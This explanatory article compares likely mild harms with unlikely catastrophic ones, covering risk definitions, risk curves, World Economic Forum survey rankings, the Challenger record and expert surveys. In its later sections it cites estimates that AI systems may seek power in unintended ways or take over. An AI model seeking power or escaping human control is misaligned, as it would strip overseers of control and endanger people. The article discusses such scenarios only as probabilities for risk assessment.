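# Comparing likely mild harms with unlikely catastrophic ones when people disagree about the greatest risk

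## Risk, likelihood and severity

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Engineers use it to design dams and reactors, and governments use it to decide which emergencies to prepare for. Comparing dangers is harder when they differ in kind. Road accidents happen every day and kill a few people at a time. A large asteroid impact may not happen for many thousands of years, but one could kill millions. Two people who agree on these facts can still disagree about which danger is "the greatest risk", because one means the most likely harm and the other means the most severe.

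Researchers have defined risk both as likelihood and as severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of the word, including an unwanted event, its cause and its probability. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, includes 11 formal definitions that Vlek gathered from the social sciences in 1996. One defines risk as the probability of an undesired consequence, another as the seriousness of the worst possible consequence, and a third as probability multiplied by seriousness. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that a committee of the field's professional society spent four years trying to agree on a definition and then gave up.

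### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one, because the liner has more safeguards against the same hazard. The paper expresses this as risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, a loose formula meant to show that more safeguards reduce a risk but never bring it to zero.

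A scenario is a described way in which harm could come about. Its likelihood is the probability that it occurs within a stated period, and its severity is how much harm it does if it occurs. One hazard can have several scenarios, each with its own likelihood and severity. For example, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an early attempt to quantify the danger from American nuclear plants, reports that an American at the time had about one chance in 130 per year of being injured in a car accident and about one in 4,000 of being killed in one.

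An estimate of likelihood can be based on counting past events or on judging the evidence. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) treats "likelihood" and "probability" as the same thing and uses "frequency" for the number of events per unit of time. Road deaths can be counted, so they have a frequency. Many catastrophes have happened once or never, and for these a probability can only express how confident someone is, given the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick defined such a probability using a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Calling an event 63.2% likely means being as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn from the basket will be numbered 632 or lower.

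Probability in this sense depends on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a Los Angeles man whose mailbox contained a rattlesnake planted by other people. The man would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Two people can therefore assign different likelihoods to the same scenario without either reasoning incorrectly, though Kaplan and Garrick held that rational observers with identical evidence must agree.

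A likelihood also needs a time horizon, the period it covers. "A 5% chance of a pandemic" means little without one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five years for accidents and natural events and two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, on the grounds that malicious threats change faster. The UK government calls severity "impact" and scores each risk's impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. It scores what it calls a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

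Severity can thus have several dimensions. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for this by describing the damage from a scenario with a list of quantities, such as lives and property, instead of one number. Counting only deaths makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it leaves out injuries, lost livelihoods and everything else that a real comparison would have to include.

Expected harm is the sum, over all scenarios, of likelihood multiplied by severity. If pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and dᵢ is the damage it does, the expected harm is p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …. "Expected" here means the average over a very large number of repetitions, which may not match the harm in any single year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the use of "risk" to mean expected harm entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some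 analysts accept no other. The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk less specifically as "the combination of" the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying that the two be multiplied.

### Three questions and a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick were engineering consultants who worked on nuclear safety, and they wanted a definition that would survive public arguments about reactors. They proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions:

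1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it that it will happen?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

To answer them, an analyst writes a table with one scenario per row. Each row holds a description of the scenario (sᵢ), its probability (pᵢ) and a measure of its damage (xᵢ). Kaplan and Garrick called such a row a triplet, and they defined the risk as the whole table, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. In a footnote they defined a hazard in the same notation as a set of pairs, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which is the same table with the column of probabilities removed. By that standard a person who ranks dangers purely by how bad they could be is ranking hazards, and has not yet said anything about risk.

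One objection is that no list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that the dangerous accidents were the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a row to the table, labelled "other", for all unlisted scenarios. They then asked what probability to give it. Analysts always have some evidence, because nothing in that row has happened yet. If it had, they would have listed it. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core. That is strong evidence against a rate of one meltdown every ten reactor-years, but very weak evidence against one every thousand. The extra row therefore makes it explicit that the list may omit rare catastrophes, but does little to help analysts estimate how likely they are.

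An analyst can use the table to draw a risk curve, a graph of the probability that harm exceeds each given size. The analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most severe, then adds up their probabilities, starting with the most severe. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* works through a case with two possible accidents that cannot both happen in the same year.

| Scenario | Deaths | Probability per year | Probability of at least this many deaths |
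|---|---|---|---|
| Accident 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Accident 2 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The curve descends in steps. It stays at 0.011 up to 10 deaths, drops to 0.001 up to 100 deaths, and then falls to zero. The area beneath it equals the expected harm, here 0.2 deaths per year. With many scenarios, the steps become small enough for the analyst to draw a smooth line through them. The left end of the line shows the chance of any harm at all, and the right end shows the largest harm that anyone considers possible.

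The best-known early curves are those of the Reactor Safety Study, which compared 100 nuclear plants with dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and other disasters. On these curves, large death tolls from non-nuclear events are about 10,000 times as likely as equally large tolls from the plants. The graph leaves out car accidents because suitable data were lacking, and its horizontal axis begins at ten deaths per event, which few car accidents reach. The curves therefore don't show that motor vehicles killed 55,791 Americans in a year, more than all the other accidents in the study's table of accidental deaths combined.

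### Why Kaplan and Garrick rejected a single number

Many people in the field summarise all this as "risk is probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick found the phrase misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". They objected that multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor harm whenever the products match, though the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". In the Delft example, ten deaths at one chance in 100 and 100 deaths at one chance in 1,000 both come to 0.1 expected deaths per year. The difficulty grows with more scenarios, because readers cannot tell from the sum whether it comes from many small accidents or one enormous one.

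A defender of the product of likelihood and severity can answer that it only measures average harm, and that two risks with the same average may differ in other ways. That seems fair, but it largely concedes that the average is only one of several things to know about a risk. The Society for Risk Analysis takes roughly this position. In its glossary, it lists both the set of triplets and the expected consequences as ways of describing risk, and warns that none of them is risk itself. It adds that expected values can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition, since a cautious decision maker may care more about the extremes than about the average.

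Kaplan and Garrick argued that a single curve is not enough, because the analyst is unsure where it lies. Their full definition, which their critics usually overlook, uses a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that disasters of a given size occur no more often than the 90% curve indicates.

Comparing whole curves does not always show which risk is greater. If one curve lies above another at every level of harm, it represents the greater risk on any reasonable view. If the curves cross, Kaplan and Garrick observed, the risks are plainly different, but nobody can readily say which is bigger. An analyst can force a ranking by reducing each curve to one number, though this involves what they called "a great loss of information".

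Officials and the public want ranked lists of risks, so people make them despite the drawbacks. According to Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, a U.S. National Research Council report on asteroids included a table of expected deaths per year worldwide, which listed asteroids beside shark attacks (three to seven deaths), earthquakes (36,000), malaria (one million) and traffic accidents (1.2 million). The traffic figure is close to the toll in an ordinary year, but the asteroid figure averages very rare, very large disasters over all the years in which nothing falls. Mark Boslough, who worked on the report, later called this kind of average "both flawed and confusing", though he said it was fairly easy to estimate. Boslough (2019) also objected that it leaves out indirect losses, such as the famine, migration and war that could follow a large disaster and might outweigh the direct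 damage.

### Hazards A and B

Comparing two invented hazards isolates the problem. Hazard A kills 1,000 people every year. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. The chance is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. Unlike in real cases, everyone knows and accepts these figures.

| Question | Hazard A | Hazard B | Greater |
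|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to kill people this year? | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | A |
| How many die if it strikes? | 1,000 | 10 million | B |
| How many deaths should one expect per year, on average? | 1,000 | 10,000 | B |
| How many people does it kill in a typical 50 years? | 50,000 | None | A |

The risk curves of the two hazards cross. For a single year, the curve for A is at 1 for every toll up to 1,000 deaths and at zero beyond that, while the curve for B is at 0.001 for every toll up to 10 million. A's curve is therefore higher up to 1,000 deaths, and B's is higher beyond that. Kaplan and Garrick declined to call either risk the bigger one when curves cross in this way. The areas under the curves do rank the hazards, at 1,000 for A and 10,000 for B. B is ten times worse on that measure, and would remain worse at any probability above 1 in 10,000 per year.

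The last two rows of the table are consistent, though they may not look it. B has a 0.999 chance of not striking in a given year, so its chance of not striking for 50 years running is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. In about 19 out of 20 such periods, A kills 50,000 people and B kills none. In the other one, B kills at least 10 million, which is at least 200 times A's toll. B's average across all periods is 500,000 deaths, although it never kills that number in any single period. Someone who judges by what happened during a working lifetime will nearly always conclude that A is the greater danger and B a theoretical worry, and will be right about that lifetime.

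A longer horizon changes the answer. After about 693 years, hazard B is more likely than not to have struck at least once, and A has killed 693,000 people. Over longer periods, B typically kills more people than A, as well as killing more on average. Over 10,000 years, B is expected to strike ten times and kill 100 million people, while A kills 10 million. The hazards are the same over any period, so a claim about which one "typically" kills more is incomplete unless it specifies the period.

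Each of the four answers in the table is correct for its own question. Someone who calls A the greater risk because it is certain to kill people this year is right, and so is someone who calls B greater because it could kill 10 million people at once. Their claims conflict only if both rank the hazards by the same measure and over the same period.

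## Stating which "greatest risk" question is being asked

"What is the greatest risk?" has no answer until the person asking it has made some choices. Six of them matter most:

1. The measure, which can be likelihood, severity, expected harm or the need for action.
2. The time horizon, such as one year or one century.
3. Whose harm counts: one person's, one country's or everyone's.
4. Which kinds of harm count, such as deaths, lost income or damage to nature.
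5. The threshold above which harm is "catastrophic", if the question uses that word.
6. Whether to assume future safeguards, and how well they will work.

Changing any one of these choices can change the ranking. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, has unintentionally shown this. For two decades it has surveyed business leaders, officials and academics about global risks, and it has reworded its questions several times. The results are opinions, so they are weak evidence of which danger is the greatest. They are better evidence of how much an answer depends on the question, especially when the same people answered two questions in the same questionnaire.

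### Likelihood, severity and need for action

The Forum last asked about likelihood and severity separately for *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021). In September and October 2020, 664 respondents scored a list of 35 risks from 1 to 5, once for how likely each was to occur in the next ten years and once for its impact on the world "if it were to occur". The Forum averaged the scores and published the ten highest-scoring risks on each measure.

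| Rank | By likelihood | By impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extreme weather | Infectious diseases |
| 2 | Climate action failure | Climate action failure |
| 3 | Human environmental damage | Weapons of mass destruction |
| 4 | Infectious diseases | Biodiversity loss |
| 5 | Biodiversity loss | Natural resource crises |
| 6 | Digital power concentration | Human environmental damage |
| 7 | Digital inequality | Livelihood crises |
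| 8 | Interstate relations fracture | Extreme weather |
| 9 | Cybersecurity failure | Debt crises |
| 10 | Livelihood crises | IT infrastructure breakdown |

Six risks are on both lists, but extreme weather comes first by likelihood and only eighth by impact, and weapons of mass destruction come third by impact but aren't on the likelihood list. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) also ranked weapons of mass destruction first by impact, and the 2020 edition ranked them second. Neither edition had them in its top ten by likelihood.

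Harms that have already begun also tend to rank higher on the likelihood list. Digital inequality already existed in 2020, so a respondent could hardly call it unlikely over the next ten years, whatever its impact.

Readers can easily lose track of which list a claim comes from. The 2021 report's executive summary ranks infectious diseases first by impact, and a page later calls climate action failure the "most impactful" long-term risk. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, repeated the climate claim in its summary, just above a list of high-impact risks that begins with infectious diseases.

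The ranking changed again when the Forum asked about concern or action. When the same respondents named the three risks that worried them most, weapons of mass destruction were not among the nine leading answers shown in the Forum's chart. The Forum also asked where the global response fell furthest short of a risk's potential impact. Climate action failure and biodiversity loss ranked highest, but respondents also picked youth disillusionment and worsening mental health, which are in neither top ten. The Forum asked separately where coordinated action could achieve the most. That may not be on the most neglected risks, because nobody may know how to reduce them.

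### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Infectious diseases ranked first in 2021 partly because of when the survey was done. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), published just before COVID-19 spread around the world, ranked them tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. Respondents expected more damage from risks including cyberattacks, water crises and a breakdown of information infrastructure. By the time the next edition came out, COVID-19 had killed more than two million people.

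The low likelihood ranking may have been reasonable, because one pandemic is little evidence of how often to expect them. The tenth place by impact is harder to defend. That question was about how bad an outbreak would be if it came, and the danger was already known. The World Economic Forum later pointed out that its 2006 edition had warned of a "lethal flu" that would disrupt travel, trade and supply chains. Respondents had also ranked infectious diseases second by impact in the 2015 edition, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but left them out of the top five in the next five editions. Their severity scores seem to have followed the news, though people also learned a good deal from COVID-19 about how much economic damage a pandemic can do.

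### How the survey's questions changed

The 2021 edition was the last with separate scores. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), respondents picked nine risks and ranked them by how much damage each could do worldwide within ten years. The Forum explained that people could rank risks more confidently than they could score them. It gave no specific reason for dropping the likelihood question. It still asked respondents when each risk would become a critical threat.

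A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) brought back scores. Respondents now rated the "likely impact (severity)" of risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) brought back a form of likelihood question. Respondents could choose up to five of 20 risks as the most likely to cause a worldwide crisis that year. For the 2025 edition, they could choose only one, from the full list of 33.

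The list of options has changed too, and respondents can only rank what is on it. Water crises were among the top five risks by impact in every edition from 2012 to 2020. They dropped out of the ranking in 2021 because the Forum had merged them with food crises into "natural resource crises". AI had no rank of its own until the 2024 edition, when the Forum separated it from other new technologies. Some dangers never make the list, and the 2021 report has a postscript on nine "frontier risks" suggested by a panel of experts, including accidental war and a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles. Marsh's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021), a press release from one of the report's sponsors, describes them as "high-impact, low-probability events". A person who ranks by severity would most want to see this kind of risk included.

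### The 2026 answers, over three time horizons

For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents had to select the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". They then had to estimate "the likely impact (severity) of the following risks", once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The World Economic Forum collected the answers in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses it received. All 1,302 answered the question about 2026, and 1,105 of them scored the severity of at least one risk. The top five answers were:

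| Rank | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geoeconomic confrontation (18%) | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather |
| 2 | State-based armed conflict (14%) | Misinformation and disinformation | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse |
| 3 | Extreme weather (8%) | Societal polarisation | Critical change to Earth systems |
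| 4 | Societal polarisation (7%) | Extreme weather | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 5 | Misinformation and disinformation (7%) | State-based armed conflict | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |

Geoeconomic confrontation (states using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons against each other) ranks first among risks over two years but 19th over ten. Biodiversity loss rises from 26th to second, and AI from 30th to fifth. Only the time horizon differs between the two rankings, since the respondents, the list of risks and the scale are the same. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), societal polarisation is the only risk that has been in the top ten over both horizons in each of the last five editions.

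The ranking also depends on how answers are counted. AI came eighth when respondents chose the most likely crisis of 2026, but 30th when they rated severity over two years. In the first question, each person could choose only one of 33 options, so the votes were spread out and 4% was enough to put AI eighth. The severity ranking averages everyone's scores, so a small group with strong fears has less effect on it. The spread of votes also meant that only 18% of respondents chose the top answer for 2026, so calling it "experts' top risk" overstates their agreement.

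### Whether "likely impact" keeps likelihood out

In 2021, the words "if it were to occur" meant that respondents should set likelihood aside. The phrase "likely impact (severity)" doesn't make this clear. One respondent could take it to mean the harm a nuclear attack would do if it happened. Another could take it to mean the harm nuclear weapons will probably do by 2028, and answer "very little" because there will probably be no attack.

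The 2026 results suggest that many people answered in something like the second way. Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards rank 28th of 33 by severity over two years, below inflation (21st) and crime (23rd). Over ten years they rank 20th, still below online harms. Over a thousand informed people are unlikely to think inflation would do more damage than a nuclear war. They more likely ranked the weapons low because they don't expect anyone to use them. The comparison with third place in 2021 is imperfect, since the respondents are different and the newer category includes "hazards", which could be fairly small accidents. Even so, a fall this large is hard to explain unless likelihood played a part.

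The gap between the two horizons supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Losing species and ecosystems does more damage over ten years than over two, so a respondent could give it a higher ten-year score without considering likelihood. But the World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th because respondents see its dangers as "still relatively distant", or as part of other risks on the list. How distant a danger is affects whether it happens within two years, not how bad it would be if it did.

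The severity rankings since 2023 are therefore best read as a blend of likelihood and severity. Nobody knows the proportions, which probably differ between respondents, so nobody can separate the two from a single score. The 2021 list, despite its age, is a better guide to which risk the experts consider worst if it happens.

### Whose harm, and which kinds

The World Economic Forum also runs a larger survey of business executives, the *Executive Opinion Survey*. In the 2024 round, over 11,000 respondents picked the five risks they thought "most likely to pose the biggest threat" to their own country within two years. This question is about harm to one country rather than to the world. It also combines likelihood and size, so an executive who thinks the biggest threat is an unlikely one has no obvious way to answer.

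The greatest danger to one country may not be the greatest danger to the world. Suppose hazard A kills 1,000 people a year, all in a country with 1% of the world's population, while hazard B threatens people everywhere equally and causes an expected 10,000 deaths a year worldwide. That country can expect 1,000 deaths a year from A and 100 from B, so A is ten times worse from its government's point of view, even though B is ten times worse for the world as a whole.

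The kinds of harm that count have varied between editions. In 2022, the Forum told respondents to consider human suffering, societal disruption, economic shock, environmental degradation and political instability. Since 2023, it has listed only populations, the economy and environmental resources. It has not told respondents how much weight to give each one. Someone who counts only deaths in the next ten years would have little reason to rank biodiversity loss second, while someone who values ecosystems for their own sake might rank it first.

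Adding a second kind of harm can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the figures for the first. If A injured 50 people for every person it killed, and B injured nobody, counting each injury as one-fifth of a death would bring A's yearly total to 11,000, above B's 10,000. Counting each injury as one-tenth of a death would bring A's total to 6,000, and B would be the greater risk again. The numbers of deaths and injuries are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how bad an injury is compared with a death, which can't be determined from accident statistics.

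### What counts as a catastrophe, and with what safeguards

The survey lets respondents decide how serious an event must be to count. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as one that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", but it doesn't put a number on "significant" or say how large a "material crisis" has to be. Two respondents with the same expectations about trade could therefore disagree about whether a trade war that slows growth everywhere qualifies.

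The word "doom" has the same problem on a larger scale in arguments about AI. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), published separate probabilities for several outcomes that others often call "doom". *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out the figures.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
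|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful" here means capable enough to make human labour obsolete. The outcomes overlap. The 20% for mass death consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% for a ruined future consists of 22% for takeover (whether or not most people survive it), the same 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other bad outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia.

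If an interviewer had asked for "the probability of doom", Christiano could have answered 20% or 46% on the same day without changing any beliefs. Two people who gave those different answers might likewise agree about everything. Christiano warned readers not to defer to his numbers and said that they shifted from day to day, so the difference between 20% and 22% means nothing, but the gap between 20% and 46% exists because the two figures are for outcomes that include different things.

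The numbers also depend on what people do to prevent a takeover. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides the 22% into 15 percentage points for AI systems that humans build and seven for smarter systems that AI builds later. These estimates assume realistic efforts at prevention. Christiano thought the 15% would be more like 50% with no effort at all, though it was not entirely clear what "no effort" would mean, since companies take some precautions just to make a product that works. Two people who quote 15% and 50% could therefore have the same view of the technology but assume different responses to it.

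The name of a risk can also include an assumption about safeguards that goes unnoticed. "Climate action failure", second on both lists in 2021, implies that governments and companies have already failed to act. "Extreme weather" has no such implication, so respondents were comparing the failure of a safeguard with a hazard. The World Economic Forum dropped such categories in its 2024 edition so that the list would cover only the risks themselves, not failures to deal with them.

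### A template for the question

A question that settles all six choices can follow this pattern:

*Over [time horizon], assuming [safeguards], which hazard has the greater [measure], counting [kinds of harm] to [whom] and [any threshold]?*

In practice the wording can be looser, as long as every choice is in it. For hazards A and B, with their original figures and counting only deaths, it produces questions such as these:

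| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Over the next year, with no new safeguards, which hazard is more likely to kill at least 1,000 people worldwide? | A (certain, against 1 in 1,000) |
| Over the next year, with no new safeguards, which hazard has the higher expected number of deaths worldwide? | B (10,000, against 1,000) |
| Over the next 50 years, with no new safeguards, which hazard is more likely to kill at least one million people worldwide in a single year? | B (about 5%, against zero) |
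| Over the next year, with a new warning system that cuts the chance of B to 1 in 20,000, which hazard has the higher expected number of deaths worldwide? | A (1,000, against 500) |

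## Estimating how likely and how severe each harm is

Unlike hazards A and B, real hazards don't have figures that everyone accepts. Analysts can count cases of a frequent harm, but for a catastrophe that has never happened they have to rely on near misses, smaller events of the same kind, models of the steps that would lead to it, or expert judgement.

### Counting a frequent harm

If independent accidents kill about 1,000 people a year, chance alone will move the yearly total by about 60 in either direction (roughly twice the square root of 1,000). One year's count therefore gives the rate to within about 6%, and ten years' counts to within about 2%. By contrast, estimates of unprecedented catastrophes often differ by a factor of ten or more.

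Counting deaths still involves judgement, because someone has to decide which ones the hazard caused, and that depends on what would have happened without it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an anonymous expert on a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover, dropping the formula might save few of them.

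### What a clean record can show

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident when *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Twenty-four flights were too few to show which group was right.

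Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of disaster, independent of other flights. The chance of n flights in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician can take the highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well to be the value of p that gives such a record only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

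For 24 flights, the limit is 3/24, or about 12%. The record was good evidence against a disaster rate of one in five flights, but it couldn't show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate was more accurate. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

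The limit is the highest rate that the record doesn't make implausible, not an estimate of the true rate. A rate of zero would fit the record even better. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on what else people know, so the rule alone doesn't show that it is 95%. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any shuttle before it, so the earlier flights were an imperfect guide to that launch.

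Fifty years without a disaster from hazard B would rule out only annual probabilities above about 6%. At 6%, B would cause an expected 600,000 deaths a year, so the record is consistent with any figure from zero to 600,000, including A's 1,000. B has the higher expected harm at any annual probability above 1 in 10,000, so it would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to show from the record alone that A is worse. Geologists can look back that far for volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, but no technology has a record that long.

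A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the disaster would leave no survivors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that anyone alive to check will find that the Earth has survived so far, whether its survival was nearly certain or extraordinarily lucky.

### Indirect evidence about unprecedented disasters

Analysts can count near misses before a disaster happens, but someone has to judge how close each one came to disaster. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and a failed seal later destroyed *Challenger*. Engineers who saw the damage took it as a warning, while managers took the safe landings as a sign that the seals had strength to spare.

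Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that predicts rare catastrophes also predicts the right number of common, less serious accidents. A model that fails this test is probably wrong about the catastrophes too. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the largest disasters may have different causes. For example, a fire that destroys a city involves wind, water supplies and overwhelmed fire crews, none of which matter much in a typical house fire.

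Another method is to break the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. In a review of AI forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, Hadshar sets out an example by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It concerns AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and covers the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
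2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability that all of these steps happen, about 14%. Carlsmith estimated a 5% probability of an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps.

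This approach makes it easier to find where two people disagree, but small differences in the probabilities compound. Raising each of the four probabilities by ten percentage points gives an overall estimate of 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%. The estimate also covers only one route to disaster, so it can be too low even if all four probabilities are right.

All these methods rely to some extent on expert judgment, and sometimes there is little other evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* launch, where engineers also lacked large statistical trials. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, decision makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. This is a good reason to ask experts for estimates, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

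### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If C stands for the catastrophe and S for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first part of the sum is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is therefore about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

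A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a fairly optimistic estimate for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. High stakes don't prevent errors in physics either. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American scientists expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

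Before a particle collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists calculated that the chance was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that people could only be here to observe an Earth that had survived.

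Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported probability is tiny, almost any other value would be higher, so allowing for error usually raises the estimate. This seems right, but the size of the increase depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and they admit that scientists have very little idea what that chance is. Their method is better at showing that a one-in-a-billion figure is too confident than at finding the right figure.

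Correcting for the chance that an estimate is wrong can change the result of a comparison. If a report puts hazard B's probability at one in a million per year, B's expected deaths are ten a year, far fewer than A's 1,000. But suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is wrong, and that B would then have a 1 in 10 chance of striking each year. B's overall probability rises to about 1 in 10,000, and its expected deaths rise to about 1,010 a year, about the same as A's. The same correction would barely affect a probability of 10%, so it matters far more for rare catastrophes than for common harms.

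Analysts can reduce the problem by using several independent arguments. When physicists examined whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, they argued that it would evaporate. They also argued that if it didn't, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Both arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and appointing a team to argue that the danger is real.

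### The MIT and Queensland survey

Most AI risks have neither a long record nor a well-tested model, so researchers have turned to surveys. Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran one of the most detailed between September and November 2025. They asked 272 experts in 37 countries, nearly all with at least two years of relevant work, about 24 AI risks ranging from discrimination to weapons.

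The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them. For severity, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the project, has published the full scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here.

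| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
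| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Experts answered for two situations. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
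|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

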